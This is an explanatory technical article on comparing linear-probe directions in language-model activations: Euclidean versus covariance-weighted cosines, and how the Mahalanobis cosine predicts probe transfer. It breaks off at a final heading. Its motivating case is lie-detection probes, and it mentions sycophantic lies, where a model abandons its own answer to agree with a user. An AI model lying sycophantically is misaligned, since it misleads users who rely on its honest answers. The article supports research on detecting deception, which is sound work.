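# Inner products for comparing directions in neural network activations, and which of them predicts probe transfer

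## Activations, probes and inner products

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from the numbers inside a neural network, for instance whether the statement the network is processing is false. Researchers train probes to detect when language models lie. They fit a probe to lies and honest answers from one setting and then want to use it in another, so it would help to know beforehand whether it will work there.

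A probe trained on one kind of data often fails on another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight language model from Meta. Each probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on plain facts also worked on logic, fiction and ethics, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to agree with a user. One way to explain or predict such a failure is to treat each probe as a direction in space and measure how closely the directions from two settings agree. The result depends on which inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, is chosen.

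### From activations to scores

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. An activation is the vector that a network holds at one layer for one input. In Llama-3.3-70B, an activation has 8,192 coordinates. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues took activations from the residual stream at layer 33 and averaged them over the tokens of the model's response.

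A linear probe has a weight vector w, called its probe direction. It scores an activation h by the product wᵀh, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. With w = (1, 2) and h = (2, 1), the score is 4. A threshold turns scores into verdicts, but researchers usually measure a probe's quality without one, using the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If three lies score 3, 2 and 0.5, and two honest answers score 1 and 0, the lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues saw this with a probe for lies told under an inverted prompt, which asks the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement counts as the lie. On ordinary true and false statements, that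 probe had an AUROC of about 0.28.

The spread of a probe's scores depends on the covariance of the activations. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to rise and fall together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. The covariance matrix S contains the covariance of every pair of coordinates, with each coordinate's variance on the diagonal, and the variance of a probe's scores is wᵀSw. Total covariance is computed over all the data, while pooled covariance is the average of the covariances within each class and so leaves out the distance between the classes. If two classes are equally large and their means differ by d, the total covariance equals the pooled covariance plus ¼ddᵀ.

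A small example from neuroimaging shows how much the covariance matters when fitting a probe. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, take two classes of measurements with two coordinates each. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first coordinate differs between the classes on average. Within each class, the coordinates have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30.

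The simplest probe takes the difference of means as its weights, here d = (3, 0), and so gives no weight to the second coordinate. The Fisher discriminant multiplies that difference by the inverse of the pooled covariance, w = S⁻¹d, which is proportional to (1, 2). It gives twice as much weight to the second coordinate, which on its own contains no information about the class. This helps because noise in the first coordinate tends to come with opposite noise in the second, so adding the second cancels some of it. The gap between the mean scores stays at 3 while the standard deviation within a class falls from 1.01 to 0.65, which for normally distributed classes raises the AUROC from 0.982 to 0.999.

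Logistic regression, the other common method, has no closed formula. It converts a score into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−wᵀh − b)), and a computer adjusts w and the offset b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. When both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and data are plentiful, the result is close to the Fisher discriminant. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe the same tilt in a language model. If activations also vary along another feature that is not orthogonal to the truth direction, the direction found by logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction, which reduces interference from that feature. They count this as a weakness because they want to find the truth direction itself, but the tilt is an advantage when the goal is only to classify the data at hand.

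A probe that does better on the source data can do worse under distribution shift, when the target data differ from the source data. If the covariance in the example changes from −0.30 to +0.30 and the class means stay the same, the weights (1, 2) add noise instead of cancelling it. Their AUROC drops to about 0.90, while the difference-of-means probe stays at 0.982. A 2024 forum post, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, reported a similar reversal with real activations from Llama-2-13b-chat, in which Fisher discriminants beat difference-of-means probes on their own distribution but did worse than them on others. Each probe had only 400 training questions, which is few for estimating a covariance over thousands of coordinates, so estimation error may explain some of the Fisher discriminants' worse performance on other distributions.

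The class means can shift too. Marks and Tegmark found that in early layers of Llama-2-13B, statements about cities and their negations separate into true and false along opposite directions. These directions then become orthogonal, and align only in later layers. In the early layers, a probe fitted only on the city statements would fail on the negations, whatever the fitting method.

### Inner products and cosines

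Let M be a symmetric matrix that is positive definite, meaning that uᵀMu is above zero for every vector u other than zero. Then uᵀMv is an inner product of u and v. The length of u is the square root of uᵀMu, and the cosine between two vectors is

cos(u, v) = uᵀMv / (√(uᵀMu) · √(vᵀMv)).

The cosine runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for orthogonal ones to 1 for identical ones. It depends on M, the matrix that defines the inner product. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have cosine 0 when M is the identity, but 0.8 when M gives the first coordinate nine times the weight of the second.

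The candidates for M in work on activations are these:

- The identity, which weights every coordinate equally and gives the Euclidean cosine.
- The covariance of the data or its inverse; the covariance of the target data gives the Mahalanobis cosine between probe directions.
- The covariance, or inverse covariance, of the unembedding vectors, which a language model uses to compute an output score for each vocabulary token; the causal inner product comes from here.
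- The Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in an activation alters the model's output probabilities, and has little in common with the Fisher discriminant except the statistician's name.

A covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than there are coordinates has no variance in some directions, so it is not positive definite and has no inverse. Researchers have to add a small constant to the diagonal or shrink the estimate in some other way.

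### Two kinds of direction

Whether to use a covariance or its inverse depends on whether one is comparing probe directions or activation directions. A probe direction is a set of weights for measuring activations. An activation direction is a displacement between activations, such as a difference of class means or a steering vector, which researchers add to activations to change what a model does. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, so they are easy to confuse.

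Activation directions and probe directions transform differently under a change of coordinates. Suppose we multiply the first coordinate of every activation by 10. This also multiplies the first coordinate of every displacement by 10, but we must divide a probe's first weight by 10 to keep its scores the same. In general, let h become Ah for an invertible matrix A. The displacement d between two activations becomes Ad. A probe with weights w needs new weights w′ that satisfy w′ᵀAh = wᵀh for all h, so w′ = A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that no fixed rule, apart from sending everything to zero, converts probe directions into activation directions consistently under every such A. Converting between them requires additional structure, which an inner product can provide.

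A language model scores a token in the same way, by taking the product of the final activation and the token's unembedding vector. Unembedding vectors therefore transform like probe directions when the coordinates change. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this to move the activations and the unembedding vectors into new coordinates without changing any output probability.

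The covariance of the activations becomes ASAᵀ under the same change. Putting this together with the new probe directions gives

(A⁻ᵀw₁)ᵀ(ASAᵀ)(A⁻ᵀw₂) = w₁ᵀSw₂,

so the product of two probe directions weighted by S does not depend on the coordinates. For activation directions the matrix that cancels is the inverse:

(Ad₁)ᵀ(ASAᵀ)⁻¹(Ad₂) = d₁ᵀS⁻¹d₂.

So S is the weight for probe directions, and S⁻¹ is the weight for activation directions. If the two are swapped, A does not cancel. The rule also makes intuitive sense, because a probe's weights affect its scores most where the data vary a lot, while a displacement stands out most where the data hardly vary. Readers who know the Mahalanobis distance between data points may expect S⁻¹ in both cases. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) point out in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* that their weighting for probes is the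 opposite of the one in that distance, because a probe's weights affect its scores most where the data vary.

Whitening is another way to see the rule. The linear map A = S^(−1/2) changes coordinates so that the data have equal variance in every direction and no correlations. It turns an activation direction d into S^(−1/2)d and a probe direction w into S^(1/2)w. The ordinary cosine between two whitened activation directions equals the cosine between the originals weighted by S^(−1). For two probe directions, the weight is S.

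Now suppose that each probe direction is the Fisher discriminant of its activation direction, with one S for both: w₁ = S⁻¹d₁ and w₂ = S⁻¹d₂. Then

w₁ᵀSw₂ = d₁ᵀS⁻¹SS⁻¹d₂ = d₁ᵀS⁻¹d₂.

The lengths match by the same step, so the S-cosine of the probes equals the S⁻¹-cosine of the activation directions. After whitening, w and d are the same vector.

With the covariance from the two-coordinate example, the Euclidean cosine can differ greatly from this common value. If two properties have activation directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the Euclidean cosine between those directions is 0, which suggests that the properties are unrelated. The corresponding probe weights, given by the Fisher discriminants, are proportional to (1, 2) and (1, 3.4). Their Euclidean cosine is 0.98, which suggests that the properties are nearly identical. The weighted cosine is 0.77 for either pair.

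The agreement requires the same S on both sides, but S usually differs between datasets. If the source probe is S₁⁻¹d₁ and the target probe is S₂⁻¹d₂, weighting by the target covariance S₂ gives d₁ᵀS₁⁻¹d₂, whereas comparing the displacements using S₂⁻¹ gives d₁ᵀS₂⁻¹d₂. The difference-of-means probe does not fit the scheme either, because it uses an activation direction directly as weights, w = d, which amounts to converting directions into weights with the identity matrix.

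### Classifier weights and activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues made the distinction for brain recordings. They imagine a surgeon who reads a classifier's weights as a map of where a brain function is located, and cuts in the wrong place. In their simplest case, one channel records a signal plus a distractor, such as the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the distractor. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, with weights (1, −1), so the two weights are equal in size even though the second channel contains no signal.

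They call the weights an extraction filter and the way the signal shows up in the channels an activation pattern. For a single filter w, the pattern is proportional to Sw, where S is the total covariance of the data. For the weights (1, 2) above, Sw is a multiple of (1, 0), the true difference between the classes. Filter and pattern generally point in the same direction only if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variances. In the terms used here, Sw turns a probe direction w into an activation direction, and the Fisher discriminant S⁻¹d turns an activation direction d into a probe direction.

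Probe weights and patterns point in different directions in language models too. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) fitted 150 logistic-regression probes across 25 reasoning tasks, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each probe takes an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning and predicts whether the model will answer correctly when that activation is copied into a run where it must answer at once. To find directions along which to turn the model's activations so that it would answer correctly without the written reasoning, they used the means of the successful and failed activations rather than the probe weights. They did this because, as Haufe and colleagues explain, a classifier's weights also cancel noise and in general do not point along the difference between the classes. Mehrafarin and Konstas report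 that this holds for their own probes.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared patterns and classifier weights with a known direction in image classifiers. They added the concept to the images themselves, for example by printing a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and used the change in activation between the same image with and without the timestamp as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, patterns were closer to the true direction than classifier weights were, but the weights separated the two groups of images better. The comparison somewhat favours patterns because the true direction is itself a displacement, but the trade-off matches the two-coordinate example.

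Researchers still compare the two kinds directly. Yao and colleagues cite work that takes plain cosines between probe weights and steering vectors, and that adds both to activations as if they were interchangeable. To be meaningful, such a cosine needs an inner product that converts one kind into the other. Plain cosines implicitly use the identity, and a low value does not show that the probe and the steering vector concern different properties. In the two-coordinate example, the Fisher discriminant and the difference of means describe the same two classes, but their Euclidean cosine is only 0.45.

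## The Euclidean cosine and its dependence on coordinates

Computing the Euclidean cosine requires only the two vectors. A covariance-weighted cosine also requires an estimate of the covariance matrix, which has about 33.6 million separate entries when activations have 8,192 coordinates, too many to estimate well from a few hundred examples. The Euclidean cosine is also correct when activations vary equally in every direction, because the covariance is then a multiple of the identity and the multiple cancels from the weighted cosine, so the two cosines are equal.

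### From the cosine to the transfer error

Under some assumptions about noise, the Euclidean cosine gives the error of a transferred probe exactly. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, consider a network that processes squares and circles, each either red or blue. A difference-of-means probe learns to tell squares from circles using only the red shapes, and then has to do the same for the blue ones. Let u_red be the mean activation for red squares minus the mean for red circles, let u_blue be the same difference for blue shapes, and let α be the Euclidean cosine between the two. The probe is w = u_red/‖u_red‖, where ‖u‖ is the Euclidean length of u, so the gap between its mean scores for blue squares and blue circles is

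wᵀu_blue = ‖u_blue‖α.

Now put the threshold halfway between those two mean scores, and suppose that the scores within each class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each mean is ‖u_blue‖α/2 away from the threshold, so the error rate is

Φ(−‖u_blue‖α / 2σ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. A cosine of 0 gives an error rate of one half, and a negative cosine gives something worse than guessing. The same assumptions give the transfer AUROC. The difference between a random square's score and a random circle's has standard deviation σ√2, so the AUROC is Φ(‖u_blue‖α / σ√2).

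Placing the threshold halfway between the blue means requires labelled blue data. If every blue score shifts upwards, a threshold set on red shapes will make more errors even though the cosine has not changed. The AUROC avoids this problem because it uses no threshold.

The assumption about σ matters more. A larger cosine means a lower error only if ‖u_blue‖ and σ stay fixed, but σ depends on the probe. It is the standard deviation along the probe w, so σ² = wᵀSw, where S is the pooled covariance of the blue shapes. Suppose three uncorrelated coordinates have within-class variances of 1, 0.25 and 4, and u_blue = (2, 0, 0). The probes (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) both have a cosine of 0.6 with u_blue, and both separate the mean scores by 1.2. The standard deviation is 0.72 along the first and 1.71 along the second, so their AUROCs are 0.88 and 0.69. The cosine ranks probes correctly when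 the variance is the same along all of them, as it is if every direction has equal variance.

Yang and colleagues found that the formula closely matched the error of a small network on synthetic data as α changed during training. They also tested Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google, on 18 concepts expressed in pairs of languages such as English and Spanish. Their theory predicts that a network's nonlinear functions weaken the alignment between contexts, so they removed the nonlinear function from the block just before the activations they measured. The cosine between contexts rose for all 18 concepts. Probe accuracy across contexts rose or held steady for 17 of them, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

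A cosine can also predict how well a probe transfers when the model changes and the task stays the same. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning text from its R1 model. The fine-tuning rotated the difference between the mean unsafe and mean safe activations by 30 to 35 degrees. If both classes had the same variance in every direction, a probe would keep a share of the class separation equal to the cosine of that angle, or 82% to 86%. The probes kept 88% to 98%, and their AUROC changed by at most 0.011. The excess is uncertain, since the margin of error on each share is 11 to 19 percentage points and ordinary chat versions of the same models showed no consistent excess. If it is real, part of the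 rotation may have been in directions to which the probe gives no weight.

### The objection from coordinates

The main objection to the Euclidean cosine is that two networks can behave identically on every input and still have different cosines between corresponding directions. Suppose the next layer computes Wh from an activation h. For any invertible matrix D, we can store Dh in place of h and replace the weights W with WD⁻¹. Every output stays the same because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh, but some cosines change unless D is a scalar multiple of an orthogonal matrix.

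The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a Euclidean cosine of 0. If we divide the first coordinate of every activation by 10, we must multiply the probes' first weights by 10 to keep the same scores, which gives (10, 1) and (10, −1). For example, the activation (2, 1) becomes (0.2, 1), and the two probes still give it scores of 3 and 1. Their cosine is now 99/101, or 0.98. In general, dividing the first coordinate by k gives a cosine of (k² − 1)/(k² + 1), which takes every value between −1 and 1 as k varies. Every transfer AUROC stays the same because the scores do, so no formula that uses only the Euclidean cosine can give the right AUROC in all coordinate systems.

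In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) made such changes to trained image classifiers and measured the cosines between activations. In a network for handwritten digits, all the predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two activations changed by 0.13 on average. In a network for small photographs, Cain used a D that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others. The predictions again stayed the same, but the nearest neighbour by cosine changed for 37% of the images.

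Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a converse for the final layer. They consider two models whose final activations have the same number of dimensions and which give every vocabulary token the same score on every input. If the activations and the unembedding vectors each span the whole space, exactly one invertible matrix converts one model's activations into the other's. Identical behaviour therefore determines the final activations only up to an invertible linear map, which need not be a rotation. They caution that middle layers, where most probes read, may not have exactly this freedom.

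### Do normalisation and training settle the coordinates?

Real transformers do not allow every invertible change of coordinates. Many language models, including Llama and Qwen, apply RMSNorm before a layer reads the residual stream, which divides the activation by its root mean square. This rules out the tenfold shrinking above. The activation (2, 1) has a root mean square of 1.58, and its shrunken version (0.2, 1) has one of 0.72. If the next weights multiply the first coordinate by 10 to undo the shrinking, the result is 2.19 times the original. The factor is 1.12 for the activation (1, 2), and fixed weights cannot correct a factor that depends on the activation.

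Li and Shen (2026) show in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* that RMSNorm still allows rotations, reflections and a uniform scaling of the residual stream, none of which changes a cosine. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. If these gains remain separate parameters, most rotations are no longer allowed. Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that this leaves only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates, provided that no two coordinates have the same gains in every layer.

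This protection does not cover every place where a probe could read. An attention head takes the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, so a compensating change to the keys can cancel any invertible linear change to the queries. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to a token's position. Yao and colleagues show that this leaves less freedom, but still enough to change cosines, because each pair of coordinates can have its own scale. The probes of Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues read the residual stream, where the argument from normalisation does apply.

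Training also depends on the choice of coordinates. A gradient descent step on an activation h adds a multiple of h to a weight vector, which changes that vector's score for another activation h′ by a multiple of hᵀh′. Rotating the activations doesn't change this product. Shrinking the first coordinate tenfold cuts that coordinate's contribution a hundredfold, so the network learns from it much more slowly. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) makes the more general point that if the initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction, rotating the activations leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged, but an arbitrary linear map does not. With Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, the slowdown in the example would be only roughly tenfold, because Adam adjusts the step size for each weight.

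Weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, also selects a scale. When a coordinate shrinks tenfold, the weights that write it shrink and the weights that read it grow, and the penalty is lowest when the two groups contribute equally. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that the form of the penalty matters in recommender models that multiply two learned matrices. Penalizing the product leaves the scale of each coordinate free, so the cosines are arbitrary, while penalizing each matrix separately fixes the scale. There is some evidence that training reproduces the same geometry from run to run. In *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018), rotations were enough to align the activations of image networks trained independently on the same data.

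Given these replies, the Euclidean cosine is a reasonable measurement of a particular trained network. Yao and colleagues agree, but add that anyone who attributes the geometry to more than one training run must show that it is stable across runs, which researchers rarely do. Someone who only wants to move a probe between datasets in one model does not need to show this, but still has no reason to weight every coordinate equally, because neither RMSNorm nor weight decay gives the activations equal variance in every direction.

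In practice the variances are very unequal, because a few coordinates of the residual stream take very large values. Researchers often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting a probe, a change of coordinates that alters cosines. Tsatsos compared the unsafe-minus-safe direction in Qwen2.5-32B with the one in its distilled version, with and without this rescaling. The average cosine was 0.98 (about 13 degrees) with raw activations and 0.86 (about 31 degrees) after rescaling. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which group of prompts he held out. He attributes this range to the few large coordinates and does not interpret the raw cosines.

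### Comparisons that survive a change of coordinates

Yao and colleagues sort common comparisons by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. Each row of the table allows more changes than the row above, so fewer comparisons are unchanged under all of them.

| Allowed changes to the activations | Comparisons that survive |
|---|---|
| Rotations, reflections and shifts | All those below, plus lengths, distances and the size of a steering vector |
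| The same, with uniform scaling | All those below, plus cosines, orthogonality and nearest neighbours |
| Any invertible linear map, with shifts | The span of a set of directions, its dimension, and whether one subspace contains another |

Transfer AUROC belongs in the last row if the probe's weights change along with the activations. So do cosines whose inner product changes with the coordinates, such as those weighted by a covariance or by the Fisher information. However, invariance under every invertible map can be a drawback. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports the criticism that a measure with this invariance treats all full-rank sets of activations as equivalent when there are more coordinates than inputs.

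Lee and Kondor use spans to define what a set of probes can detect. If every probe scores a displacement as zero, none can distinguish two activations that differ by that displacement. A set of 11 probes on Qwen-2.5-7B, whose activations have 3,584 coordinates, can therefore detect differences in at most 11 dimensions, whichever coordinates we use. To move probes to another model without labels, Lee and Kondor matched only these dimensions. Probes for five properties, including toxicity and jailbreaking, then reached AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.97 on Mistral-7B.

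Lee and Kondor also measured the fraction of a new probe's direction that lies in the span of an existing set of probes. This fraction compares Euclidean lengths, so it generally depends on the coordinates, although whether the direction lies entirely in the span does not. For a probe that detects privacy violations, the fraction in the span of eight other probes was 0.014. Transfer through that span still gave an AUROC of 0.68 on each of two other models, and Lee and Kondor attribute this to correlations between the properties being detected. Probes with no Euclidean overlap can have strongly correlated scores, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do with the covariance from the earlier two-coordinate example.

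### What counts as a small cosine

In high dimensions, a cosine that looks negligible can be much larger than chance would produce. If one direction is taken as the first axis and a second unit vector is drawn uniformly at random, the cosine between them is the second vector's first coordinate. By symmetry, this coordinate has a mean of 0. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and each averages 1/d, so the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d. For Llama-3.3-70B, where d is 8,192, the standard deviation is 0.011, so a cosine of 0.1 is nine standard deviations from zero.

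A cosine of 0.1 can also be enough for useful transfer. If variance is equal in every direction, the formula of Yang and colleagues gives an AUROC at this cosine of 0.58 when the target class means are 3 standard deviations apart, 0.76 when they are 10 apart, and 0.98 when they are 30 apart. So we can't tell much about transfer from a low cosine without also knowing how well separated the target classes are.

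A baseline of 0.011 is too low for directions estimated from real activations. Sampling error in a class mean has the same covariance as the activations, up to scale, so even unrelated difference-of-means directions tend to line up with the directions of highest variance. If two random vectors have covariance S, the standard deviation of their cosine is roughly 1/√r, where r = (tr S)²/tr(S²) and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The quantity r is an effective number of dimensions, which equals d when all variances are equal but can be far smaller. With r = 100, the standard deviation is 0.1, so a cosine of 0.1 is unremarkable. The baseline also depends on the coordinates. As Yao and colleagues point out, directions that are uniformly random in one coordinate system are no longer uniform after some coordinates are stretched more than others.

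A safer baseline uses directions built from the same activations with unrelated labels. Tsatsos made 38 of these, for instance by splitting the prompts by length or by whether they began with "How". Distillation rotated them about as much as it rotated the direction for harmful requests, and in all four model families it rotated the direction for prompt length more than the one for harmful requests. So in these models, a rotation of 30 to 35 degrees is not a sign that distillation did anything unusual to the representation of harmfulness.

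## The Mahalanobis cosine and why it should track probe transfer

The Mahalanobis cosine compares two probe directions by weighting their inner product with the covariance of the target data. For probe directions w₁ and w₂, it is

cos_S(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀSw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀSw₁) · √(w₂ᵀSw₂)),

where S is the total covariance of the target data. Usually w₁ is a probe from the source data and w₂ is a reference probe trained on the target data. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues adopted this measure because activations vary mostly along a small number of directions. They put the effective number of dimensions in their data below 100, in a space of 8,192. Two probes can differ along the remaining directions with hardly any effect on their scores, but the Euclidean cosine gives those differences full weight.

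The Euclidean and Mahalanobis cosines can differ greatly even with two coordinates. Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes are (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1). Their Euclidean cosine is 0.98, but their Mahalanobis cosine is 0 because its numerator is 100 × 0.1 × (−0.1) + 1 × 1 × 1 = 0. Each probe's first weight is a tenth the size of its second, but the first coordinate's standard deviation is ten times the second's, so each coordinate accounts for half the variance of each probe's scores. With the same data, the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a Euclidean cosine of −0.8 and a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.83.

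### A correlation between two sets of scores

The Mahalanobis cosine is the Pearson correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. If m is the mean activation, a probe's score for h differs from its average by wᵀ(h − m). The covariance of the two probes' scores is the average product of these differences. Since S is the average of (h − m)(h − m)ᵀ, this covariance is w₁ᵀSw₂, the numerator of the cosine. The denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the ratio is their correlation.

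So we can run both probes on the target data and correlate their scores, without estimating each of the 33.6 million entries of S. A correlation of 0.5 from 400 examples has a standard error of about 0.04, however many coordinates the activations have. This standard error is for two fixed probes, and training a good reference probe still takes many labelled examples.

A correlation doesn't change when we add a constant to every score, so the Mahalanobis cosine, like the AUROC, contains no information about where to put the threshold. If the cosine equals 1, each probe's scores are an increasing linear function of the other's. The two probes then rank the target examples identically and have the same AUROC for any labels, even if their weights differ.

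The invariance also follows from the Mahalanobis cosine being a correlation between scores. When an invertible linear map changes the activations and we adjust the probes to match, every score stays the same, so their correlation does too. For example, the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a Mahalanobis cosine of 0 if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have unit variance. Shrinking the first coordinate tenfold turned these probes into (10, 1) and (10, −1) and raised their Euclidean cosine to 0.98. But it also reduced the first coordinate's variance to 0.01, so the numerator of the Mahalanobis cosine is still 0.01 × 10 × 10 − 1 × 1 = 0.

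The Mahalanobis cosine does not depend on the coordinates, but it does depend on the dataset. For the directions (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1), it is 0 when the variances are 100 and 1, and 0.9998 when they are 1 and 100. This helps in studying transfer, because a probe from dataset A may work on dataset B while B's probe fails on A. The Euclidean cosine between the two probes is the same in both cases, but the Mahalanobis cosine can differ because it uses the covariance of the dataset on which the probe is tested.

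### The name and an opposite weighting

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte credit the name to Bolme and colleagues, who introduced it for face recognition in 2003. They add that research on agreement between classifiers uses an algebraically identical quantity.

Face recognition compares images, which are data points, so it uses the inverse covariance instead of the covariance. *A Multifaceted Independent Performance Analysis of Facial Subspace Recognition Algorithms* (2013) transforms the image vectors using the standard deviation of each dimension, then takes their ordinary cosine. *Extraction and Integration of Genetic Networks from Short-Profile Omic Data Sets* (Iacovacci, Peluso and colleagues, 2020) compares mutant yeast strains by the concentrations of chemical elements and amino acids in their cells, and gives the formula for the cosine with the inverse covariance.

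Applying that formula to probe directions reverses the weighting. In the first example, with variances of 100 and 1, the inverse covariance gives a cosine of 0.9998 instead of the correct value of 0.

### From signal-to-noise ratio to cosine

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte prove a formula that links the Mahalanobis cosine to the transfer AUROC. Let the target data have two equally large classes, with a difference of means d and pooled covariance P. For any source probe w, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) on the target data is

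s = wᵀd / √(wᵀPw),

which is the gap between the mean scores divided by the standard deviation within a class. The proof expresses both the AUROC and the cosine in terms of s.

The total covariance, as before, is the pooled covariance plus a term for the class means, each of which lies ½d from the overall mean:

S = P + ¼ddᵀ.

The variance of the probe's scores over all the target data is therefore wᵀPw + ¼(wᵀd)², or wᵀPw(1 + s²/4).

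For normally distributed scores, the AUROC follows from the formula of Yang and colleagues for red and blue shapes, with s in place of ‖u_blue‖α/σ:

AUROC = Φ(s/√2).

This holds even if the two classes have different covariances, because the difference between a random positive score and a random negative one still has variance 2wᵀPw.

The reference probe is the Fisher discriminant of the target data, r = P⁻¹d. Since Pr = d, the gap wᵀd equals wᵀPr. Dividing by the lengths of w and r under P shows that s is the P-weighted cosine between w and r, multiplied by

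z_max = √(dᵀP⁻¹d).

A cosine cannot exceed 1, so no probe has an SNR above z_max. The reference probe reaches this maximum because its cosine with itself is 1.

The Mahalanobis cosine between w and r has three parts:

wᵀSr = wᵀPr + ¼(wᵀd)(dᵀr) = wᵀd(1 + z_max²/4)

wᵀSw = wᵀPw(1 + s²/4)

rᵀSr = z_max²(1 + z_max²/4).

When we divide the first by the square roots of the other two, the factor √(wᵀPw) combines with wᵀd to give s, and the result is

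cos_S(w, r) = (s/z_max) · √((1 + z_max²/4) / (1 + s²/4)).

For a given target dataset z_max is fixed, so the cosine depends on the source probe only through s. As z_max grows, √(1 + z_max²/4)/z_max approaches ½, and the cosine approaches

s / √(4 + s²).

We can check the formula on the two-coordinate example from neuroimaging. The best probe for the source data had weights (1, 2). After the covariance between the coordinates changed from −0.30 to +0.30, the best probe became (1, −2). The old probe still has an SNR of 1.79 and an AUROC of 0.90 on the new data, although its Euclidean cosine with the new probe is −0.6, which would suggest that it ranks examples backwards. With z_max at 4.63, the formula and the direct calculation from S both give a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.73. The limit formula gives 0.67 because z_max is too small here for the limit to be accurate.

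Using the total rather than the pooled covariance matters a great deal. With the pooled covariance P as the weight, the cosine is exactly s/z_max, so it falls as the best probe improves, even when the source probe's performance stays the same. In the earlier example with equal variance in every direction and a Euclidean cosine of 0.1, the source probe's AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.98 as the class means moved from 3 to 30 standard deviations apart. The pooled cosine stays at 0.1, while the Mahalanobis cosine rises from 0.18 to 0.83. The Mahalanobis cosine rises because the total covariance includes the distance between the classes, which gives more weight to directions that separate them widely.

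### Two curves that nearly cancel

When z_max is large, both the AUROC and the Mahalanobis cosine are S-shaped functions of s, steep near s = 0. They flatten at almost the same rate away from 0, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

At s = 0, the AUROC rises by 1/(2√π), or 0.282, per unit of s, and the cosine rises by ½. The slope of AUROC against cosine is the ratio of these, 1/√π, or about 0.564. At s = 1 the AUROC curve has 78% of its central steepness and the cosine curve has 72%. At s = 2 the figures are 37% and 35%. In general, the slope is

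(1/√π) · e^(−s²/4) · (1 + s²/4)^(3/2).

The exponential factor appears because the AUROC flattens, and the last factor because the cosine flattens. Their product rises slightly at first, so the slope peaks at 0.629 when s = √2, then returns to 0.564 at a cosine of about 0.73. Beyond that point the exponential factor dominates, and the slope falls to 0.12 at s = 4.

The line through the centre is AUROC = 0.5 + cosine/√π. The table compares it with the exact values for large z_max.

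| SNR (s) | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | AUROC from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.243 | 0.638 | 0.637 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.921 | 0.899 |
| 3 | 0.832 | 0.983 | 0.969 |
| 4 | 0.894 | 0.998 | 1.005 |

The line is never more than 0.023 too low, but for cosines above 0.886 it gives an impossible AUROC of more than 1. Changing the sign of s changes the sign of the cosine and reflects the AUROC about 0.5, so s = −1 gives a cosine of −0.447 and an AUROC of 0.240.

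The formula can also be used to calculate the Mahalanobis cosine from an AUROC. An AUROC of 0.55, about what truth probes scored on sycophantic lies, corresponds to a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.09. An AUROC of 0.28, like that of the inverted-prompt probe on ordinary statements, corresponds to −0.38. Under these assumptions, a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.1 always corresponds to an AUROC of 0.56, while the same Euclidean cosine can correspond to different AUROCs.

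### The cosine as a measure of performance

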